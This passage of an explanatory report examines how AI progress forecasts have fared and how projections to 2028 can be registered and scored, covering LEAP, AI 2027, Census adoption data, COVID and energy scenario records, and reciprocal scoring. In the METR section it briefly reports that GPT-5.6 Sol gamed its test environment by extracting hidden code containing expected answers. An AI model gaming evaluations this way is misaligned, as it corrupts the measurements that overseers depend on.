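One participant's self-assessment, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows the same pattern. The participant's predictions, registered in December 2024, were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. This isn't independent confirmation, because the participant answered the same questions at about the same time as the other participants.

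### LEAP's first results

LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, began in 2025, so its record is short. One of its questions, about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (a test of difficult programming problems), is already effectively settled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test's problems change over time and later scores may be lower, but the question can't resolve below 33%.

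The experts therefore expected a level at the end of 2030 that AI reached years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The tournament results also suggest this, although the 2025 survey shows that experts do not always underestimate progress. We also can't tell from one question whether the experts' full distributions were too narrow, because a forecaster with a median of 14% may still have given 33% a fair chance.

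In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon for the end of that year. That question has not resolved yet. The METR employee mentioned earlier writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering predictions for the same date already felt "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

LEAP's scenario question will take much longer to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year survey, but the vote on whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid is due in December 2030. The institute will have to extend the panel or reconvene it to score its members' predictions.

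### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave dates for many intermediate steps, so the story can be checked before its main events are due. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, with 100% meaning exactly on pace.

The value of the leading AI company is a rough example. In the story, it reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story appeared in April and reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace.

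The AI Futures Project put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. The group reasonably didn't want these to dominate the grade, so it averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. A grader who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore influence the grade to some extent.

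The individual results vary widely:

- **Software repair.** *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Speed-up of AI research.** Progress was well behind the story. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this is mostly because the group now thinks AI tools were less helpful at the start than it had assumed, not because they improved slowly.
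- **Competition.** The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The group now estimates zero to two months.

The time-horizon forecast was about right as intended but too fast as published. Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which the story's dates come true. They grew at only 66% of the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

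The disagreement will be larger for 2026. In a typical run of the old model, the time horizon at 80% success reaches about three work weeks by the end of the year. In a path the group constructed by hand with its newer model, it reaches about a year, or roughly 17 times as long, although both reconstruct the same story.

The group also used the grade to revise its dates. In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

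A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The simple calculation then puts the end of the step between spring 2028 and March 2029. A few months of new evidence can therefore move the date by up to about 14 months, even assuming the pace itself stays constant.

A single story contains no scenario weights, so even careful grading by the group can't test anyone's weights. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that spelling out a specific path can be useful even if that path is unlikely. A low grade on one detail is therefore weak evidence against the group's general view of AI, and a high grade doesn't show that the group assigned the right probability to rapid progress.

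### Dates that moved later, and back

During 2025, several forecasters who had expected AI to soon automate its own development moved their dates later rather than earlier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, records one such change. Its author lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% at the beginning of 2025 to about 15% later that year.

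Some forecasts moved back to earlier dates within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group uses this term for AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. The reasons included METR's revised set of tasks and its results for three new AI systems.

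A reversal like this isn't necessarily a mistake. If a forecaster can predict that her next revision will move her date earlier, she should make it now. Good forecasts will therefore sometimes move back and forth as evidence arrives.

Company predictions can also be too early. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction more precisely and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to predict intermediate steps too, which would have allowed earlier checks.

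### What firms expected, and what they did

The best record for AI adoption comes from the Census Bureau's survey. As the first section reported, firms' plans from the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22% would be using AI six months later, which was 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points too high. A forecast of no change from the winter's 18% would have been 2.6 to 3.8 points too low.

In principle, anyone can compare the use firms expected in each two-week wave with actual use 13 waves later, but the two changes of wording described earlier leave few pairs with matching questions. Firms answered the narrower question before 17 November 2025, and the outcomes of plans stated after about 19 April 2026 fall after the switch to "Super Intelligence". Only about 11 waves lie between those dates. Neighbouring waves also share most of the same economic news, so they provide far fewer than 11 independent tests.

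A close match between the totals can hide many wrong predictions by individual firms. A firm that planned to use AI but didn't cancels out one that started without planning to. The Bureau invites the same panel every 12 weeks, so it could measure these errors by comparing each firm's plan with its answer 24 weeks later. If the two kinds of error happened to cancel out in 2026, they may not in a year when, for example, credit becomes scarce.

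There is no comparable test of adoption forecasts made several years ahead. Predictions by consultancies and AI companies are especially hard to grade if they don't name a survey. Suppose a consultancy had predicted that half of firms would be using AI by 2026. Its critics could cite one respectable survey, the Census Bureau's, which found about 25% of firms using AI, and its defenders could cite another, the survey of executives in four countries, which found 69%.

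### Conditional forecasts: the COVID-19 hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub provides a much larger test of conditional forecasts, with 14 rounds of projections published between February 2021 and November 2022. It did not assign probabilities to its scenarios, so its record can't be used to judge scenario weights.

Howerton and colleagues first examined the assumptions. Most rounds had two uncertain drivers, each with a low and a high value, such as 70% and 80% of people vaccinated. If the actual figure fell between the two, the scenarios had "bracketed" it. Where they compared vaccination week by week, they counted it as bracketed if this was true in at least half of the weeks. They could check 19 of the 28 drivers, and the scenarios had bracketed 14. Actual vaccination was above both assumed values in one round and below both in another.

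Events that no scenario included did more damage to the projections. New variants of the virus made the assumptions wrong in half of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub cancelled one further round before publication because Omicron had appeared. In response, it made the arrival of a new variant one of the two drivers in later rounds, and later still it described broad types of variant instead of specific ones. AI scenarios could likewise include a broad category such as "a new training method speeds up progress" without saying which method.

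Projections could be poor even when the scenarios rested on good assumptions. In two rounds, the scenarios bracketed how contagious the Delta variant was, but the teams still misjudged the timing and size of its wave. Protection from vaccines faded faster than they expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low. Projections of the first Omicron wave were much better, partly because the scenarios drew on early data from South Africa.

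For the weeks and scenarios closest to what happened, the evaluators then checked the teams' 95% intervals:

| Weekly outcome | Typical single model | Combined projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

Each figure is the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals, so it should have been about 95%. The combined intervals missed about four times as often as they should have, so the abstract's phrase "near target levels" is generous. But the single models' intervals missed far more often.

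The hub combined the models by linear pooling, after dropping the highest and lowest values. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that linear pooling makes calibrated forecasts too wide, but here the extra width offset part of the overconfidence. Linear pooling also did better than averaging the models' quantiles, which removes much of the disagreement between them. The combined projection ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons with the individual models and among the top three in 39.

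It also beat a simple model in which the numbers stay the same. Its average error score was 46% better for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. But the results varied greatly between rounds, and in the worst round its score for cases was more than three times as bad as the simple model's.

The hub's scenario projections did, however, score 41% to 104% worse, depending on the outcome being projected, than ordinary forecasts made only four weeks ahead. This was to be expected, since the forecasters had more recent data for most of the period. Both correctly identified whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 34% for assuming that the current trend continues. The scenario projections identified only 24% of the increases, which were the periods when hospitals most needed a warning.

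Howerton and colleagues had to choose the scenarios closest to what happened after the fact, which favors the scenario projections. The results therefore show how useful conditional forecasts can be once someone knows which condition applies, but a planner preparing in 2026 for the end of 2028 does not know that.

### Weights: the US energy outlooks

Energy analysts have come closer to testing weighted scenarios against a point forecast. The US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook contains a main projection, the "reference case", and several alternative scenarios without probabilities. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compared the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009, with actual values for 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales.

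On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The agency had designed the scenarios to show how sensitive its results were to a few assumptions, and had never claimed that they covered the likely outcomes. But anyone who used them as a range of possible outcomes would have been misled.

Kaack and colleagues scored the scenarios as a mixture, giving equal weight to the reference case, the highest figure from any scenario and the lowest. For gas prices and electricity sales, the two quantities they show in detail, the mixture had only a slightly better CRPS than the reference case alone.

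The formula for the CRPS shows why. In an invented example, the reference case is 100, the other two values are 95 and 105, and the outcome is 130. The point forecast has a penalty of 30. The three values are also 30 away from the outcome on average, but the CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two draws from them, which leaves a penalty of 27.8. If the outer values had been 70 and 130, the penalty would have been 16.7.

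Better weights could not have reduced the penalty as much. The lowest penalty possible with scenarios of 95, 100 and 105 was 25, which required putting all the weight on 105. In this example, and probably in many of the actual outlooks, the main problem was that the scenarios were too close together.

The alternative that did best does not use the scenarios. An analyst collects the agency's past errors for each number of years ahead, calculates their standard deviation, and centers a bell curve with that standard deviation on the new reference case. If past forecasts five years ahead had errors with a standard deviation of 12%, a new forecast of 100 would have an 80% interval of about 85 to 115. This method ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second for 14. It was significantly better than the equally weighted scenarios for almost all of the quantities.

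Nobody has a long record of errors for AI forecasts, but Kaack and colleagues also tested a substitute that needs only past values of the quantity. It sets the width of the bell curve by how much the quantity has changed over periods of the same length. This method ranked first for three quantities and second for eight. Even this method would be difficult to apply to AI adoption, since the Census series with the present scope is only about a year old.

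The energy test has limits. The evaluators chose the equal weights themselves, the highest and lowest values did not come from a single scenario, and each quantity had only about 30 years of data. The test shows that adding narrow scenarios to a point forecast helps little, but it does not show that carefully judged weights on a wide set of scenarios would fail. Kaack and colleagues still recommend publishing scenarios next to a probability distribution, because they help readers understand the assumptions.

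For AI, there is no direct test of weighted scenarios against point forecasts on the same questions. The appliedAI Institute's projections run until 2029, and the vote on LEAP's scenarios comes later still. The New York Fed's forecast of December 2007 is an encouraging example from economics, but it is a single case, and the bank's staff had better information than most. The AI Futures Project now combines three weighted methods of predicting the automated coder into one forecast (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Those weights apply to methods instead of scenarios, and the forecast's outcome isn't known yet either.

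### How simple trends did

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result is less relevant to AI benchmarks, which moved quickly.

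Energy forecasts have a similar record. A forecast that each quantity would stay at its latest value beat the official outlook for 10 of the 18 quantities, mainly because several old trends had flattened. A straight line through the last seven years was significantly better than the outlook for eight. But Kaack and colleagues chose seven years because that number worked best in the test period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

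Simple trends have done less well where AI has accelerated. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 already looks too slow for 2026, as explained earlier, although the year-end value isn't known yet. Revenue in 2025 also outpaced the trend that many forecasters in the AI Digest survey assumed, which was that it would double or triple in a year. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

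A forecaster can also extend the wrong trend. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built a model that predicted advanced AI from spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. According to a review quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both models were close on spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. Over four years, that is an 81-fold improvement instead of a threefold one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of a fairly easy image-recognition task, where progress was slower than in the most advanced AI.

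Raising the next forecast to correct for such errors can make it worse. Kaack and colleagues shifted each new reference case in the energy outlooks by the median of its past errors. For most quantities the corrected forecast was less accurate, because the earlier bias had not lasted. AI forecasters have little reason to expect their bias to last either, since in 2025 they underestimated scores on related tests of cybersecurity and computer use but overestimated scores on SWE-bench.

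## How can a projection to 2028 be set up so that it can be checked?

The evaluators of the COVID-19 hub had to decide afterwards which scenarios had come closest to what happened, and the grade for *AI 2027* depended on how the graders averaged their results. A forecaster who projects AI adoption to the end of 2028 can avoid such problems by publishing rules in advance for choosing the closest scenario and averaging the results.

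### What to publish

Suppose she registers her projection on 1 January 2027. On that day she publishes:

- the scenarios, with a test that will show which one occurred
- the weights, including one for "none of these"
- a predictive distribution for each quantity in each scenario
- the source, date and resolution criterion for each quantity
- the scoring rule and some simple comparison forecasts
- the name of the person who will decide the outcome, and a deadline for the decision

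A forecaster should store her projection where she can't edit it, such as a public archive that dates every upload. If she changes her mind later, she should add a new version and leave the old ones in place.

Whoever judges a projection should have no stake in the result. For most quantities the judge only looks up a number, but the organization that publishes it may have ties to the companies being measured. Epoch AI discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. A projection that relies on such numbers should name a second source, although neither arrangement means that the numbers are wrong.

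### Comparison forecasts and checkpoints

Readers can't tell much from a forecast's score unless they can compare it with the score of a forecast that took no skill. The next table gives three such forecasts for the Census Bureau's national share. All three start from the share in early October 2026, 24.6%, and the two trend forecasts also use the share in mid-November 2025, 17.3%.

| Comparison forecast | End of June 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
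|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Straight line | 31% | 35% | 43% |
| Trend in the logarithm of the odds | 32% | 38% | 50% |

Firms' own plans provide a fourth comparison for June 2027. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The forecaster can't know the answers from the winter of 2026–27 yet, but she can register now that she will use the last survey wave of 2026 as a forecast for June.

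In the table, the two trends are only about one percentage point apart in June 2027, so a checkpoint then can't distinguish between them, but it can show whether adoption has stalled. Checkpoints in 2027 also leave some forecasts that a judge can score if the Bureau drops its question in 2028. But they provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a forecast that is too high in June will probably still be too high in December. Accuracy six months ahead also may not carry over to two years.

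Adding more quantities helps only if they are loosely related. By the formula given earlier, ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 2.5 and take far less work. Software benchmarks tend to rise together, so she should choose only one or two.

Adding a measure of messier work would be useful, since Naam argues that benchmarks overstate progress in real work. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked AI systems in November 2026 to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If METR agreed to repeat the exercise, the share of evaluations that its staff find useful would be a good quantity to project.

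### When the Census question changes

Between November 2025 and June 2026, four widely used measures of AI changed or became much less useful. The first was the Census Bureau's survey, which began asking a broader question in November 2025. A forecast of 12% for the end of 2025, up from about 9% in the middle of the year, would have looked much too low next to the 17.3% reported for mid-November, and nobody could have worked out how much of the gap was forecasting error rather than the change in question.

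The resolution criterion should therefore quote the survey question word for word. If the Bureau tests the old and new wordings at the same time, the judge can use the ratio between the two results to convert the new figures. Without that overlap, the forecast question closes, and the judge scores only the checkpoints that have already passed. A change of name, such as the one to "Super Intelligence", needs a milder rule, because closing the forecast question after every small edit would soon leave nothing to score. The forecaster could keep the series open and accept a small error.

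More changes are likely before the end of 2028. In September 2026 the Bureau proposed moving three more AI questions into its regular questionnaire (Learn Laws, *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*, 2026). Only firms that say they use AI would have to answer them, so a busy manager might say no to avoid the extra questions.

The survey also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the US president's office. That office approved a three-year extension in May 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* request. The expiry date on the survey form (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025) is 31 May 2028, seven months before the projection ends. The office will probably renew its approval, but the questions could be revised then.

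Data can also be missing, as they were during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. The forecaster could specify the average of the last six two-week values of 2028, because together they cover each of the six panels of firms once. If some values are missing, the judge would average the rest, but if fewer than three exist, the question would close.

### When METR corrects or replaces its measure

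METR's time horizon comes from a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software also penalised high values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the time horizons of the strongest AI systems, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At a doubling time of 130.8 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

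The same note shows that better results can lower a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks shorter than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes, the model's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay flat to allow for failures on easy tasks. Forecasters can't be expected to predict which curve METR will use in 2028.

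If METR corrects its values, a fair rule is to judge every forecast against the corrected ones. The judge uses METR's values as of 31 March 2029 for AI systems released by the end of 2028, and recalculates the trend-based comparison forecasts from the same table. The forecaster should also register the growth she expects relative to a named system, because a correction that lowers both systems' values by a similar percentage hardly changes their ratio.

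If METR changes its tasks, the question needs a different rule. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If METR has tested at least three AI systems on both the old and the new tasks, the judge can convert results using the median ratio between their scores on the two sets. Otherwise the question closes at the last checkpoint.

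METR doesn't promise to test every important system, so a forecast of its highest published value is partly a forecast of which systems it will test. The registration should specify that attempts to cheat count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated such attempts.

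### When a benchmark loses its value

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 system had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every problem except those would score about 84%.

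AI systems had also seen some of the answers in training. All the leading systems that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The AI Digest readers who predicted 88% for the end of 2025 were therefore probably predicting, in part, how much of the test AI systems would memorise. The same is true of the appliedAI Institute's thresholds above 90%.

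Scores can also jump without any new AI system. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that AI systems use to take the test, and their scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The forecaster should name the publisher and the version number. If the publisher or the benchmark's creator declares the benchmark invalid, the question closes, and the judge reports the overall result with and without that question. A successor such as SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI now recommends, can't simply replace the original benchmark, because scoring 80% on one may require very different skill from scoring 80% on the other.

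In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. A month later it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total. It kept the first version available, so the judge can use the version the forecaster named and report the corrected one next to it. If nobody has tested the newest AI systems on the old version, the judge uses the corrected one. The forecaster should then have the comparison forecasts recalculated from older systems' scores on the corrected problems.

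### Updating the weights

New evidence will arrive before the end of 2028. The right way to change the weights is Bayes' rule, the same multiplying and rescaling that the appliedAI Institute could apply to its triggers. Suppose the scenarios are a plateau, continued progress and faster progress, with weights of 5%, 50% and 45%. The forecaster registers a signal, such as a stated test result by the end of June 2027, and writes down how likely it is in each scenario. All the figures are invented:

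| | Plateau | Continued | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Chance of the signal | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight × chance | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| New weight if the signal occurs | 1% | 36% | 64% |
| New weight if it does not | 8% | 61% | 31% |

The last row uses the chances that the signal does not occur, which are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4. Forecasters easily forget to update when a signal does not occur, because a missed deadline attracts less attention than a new record. The signal has an overall chance of 42%. If she averages the two possible new weights on faster progress, counting the one that follows the signal at 42% and the other at 58%, she gets back to 45%, so she can't expect the update to raise or lower that weight on average.

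The original weights must still be scored. A firm that made its plans in January 2027 relied on the 45%, and it gains nothing from a better figure six months later. If only the final version counted, a forecaster could wait until December 2028 and put 99% on the scenario that had clearly occurred.

If progress is faster, the logarithmic penalty is 0.80 for the original weights and 0.45 for the updated ones. If progress merely continues, the penalties are 0.69 and 1.04, so the update made the forecast worse. The judge should report each version's penalty and can add an average weighted by how long each version was in force. If the update comes six months into a two-year projection and progress is faster, that average is 0.54. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes a more elaborate statistical model that accounts for when a forecaster made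 each of several forecasts on the same question.

Treating related signals as independent can make the weights much too extreme. An AI system that does well on one coding test usually does well on the next, so a similar result on a second test adds little information. If the forecaster multiplies by 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 again anyway, the weight on faster progress rises from 64% to 78%, and a third such test would take it to 88%.

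She should instead ask how likely the second result is in each scenario once the first has occurred. If those chances are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the weight on faster progress rises only to 65%. People find such conditional chances hard to estimate, so it may be simpler to register one signal from each group of related tests and ignore the others.

### Asking about early indicators

A panel can help identify which signals are worth registering. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how their answers would change given certain test results.

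They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines gains from more computing power and better algorithms. If a new AI system used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed only half as much to do the same job, effective compute would have grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

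The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. A score above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have done little to change either group's forecast, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

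Bayes' rule can turn these answers into the strength of a signal. The superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, which means that they considered success at month-long projects 2.5 times as likely if progress was going to speed up as if it was not. For the experts the factor was 1.03, so the same signal would hardly have moved them. (These are rough figures, since the medians may come from different people.)

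The pilot can't show whether any of these probabilities was right, and 18 people are too few to represent their fields. The result also depends on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would have to judge how much computing power one AI system's advantage over another was worth. Even an agreed signal may not settle the larger dispute. The experts' median estimates for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold speed-up didn't close that gap.

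The definition matters because it determines which later evidence a judge can use. A judge could not resolve the pilot's question with METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, because that estimate covers one company, uses a different measure and starts from a later baseline. The thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR's staff had not expected such a large speed-up, and that Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

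In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, started with four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advanced, how many developers led the field, and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts then named and ranked developments that would make each scenario more likely. The organisers turned roughly the top 20 into forecasting questions, many of them linked to possible policies, and about 20 people answered them over two days.

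One question was whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on policies for computer hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one or two different participants could have changed the gap considerably. Metaculus also warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. The workshop is a good model for choosing indicators, but it can't show how much a policy would change the outcome.

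*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates to illustrate the difficulty. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths in a future with a mandate, because governments introduce mandates when many people are dying. The remedy is to ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same.

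### Grading forecasters before the outcome

Before the outcome of a forecast for the end of 2028 is known, researchers can score how well forecasters predict one another. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and smaller errors earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict their median is to work out the right answer.

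This differs from LEAP's question about the share of panelists who will choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster who believes that a surge has a 25% chance, and expects the other team to agree, answers 25%, which is still a probability.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 members of the public on ten questions that would resolve within a month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), while a control group got no reward for either. The median participant beat the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations with prizes for accuracy, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used five quantiles of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than prizes for accuracy (0.51 against 0.61), which is a drawback for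 anyone who wants full distributions.

The second study shows that agreement between forecasters does not prove accuracy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

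People can also cheat, or settle on an easy answer that they expect others to give. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes not reported their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that the gains from such methods may be modest and limited to one to five years ahead, a period that includes the end of 2028.

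Private information is a particular problem for AI forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who knows something the other team does not would do best to ignore it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But that calculation assumes each person can find the fact independently. An employee who has seen an unreleased AI system at work may have the best evidence about 2028, and she would score better by leaving it out.
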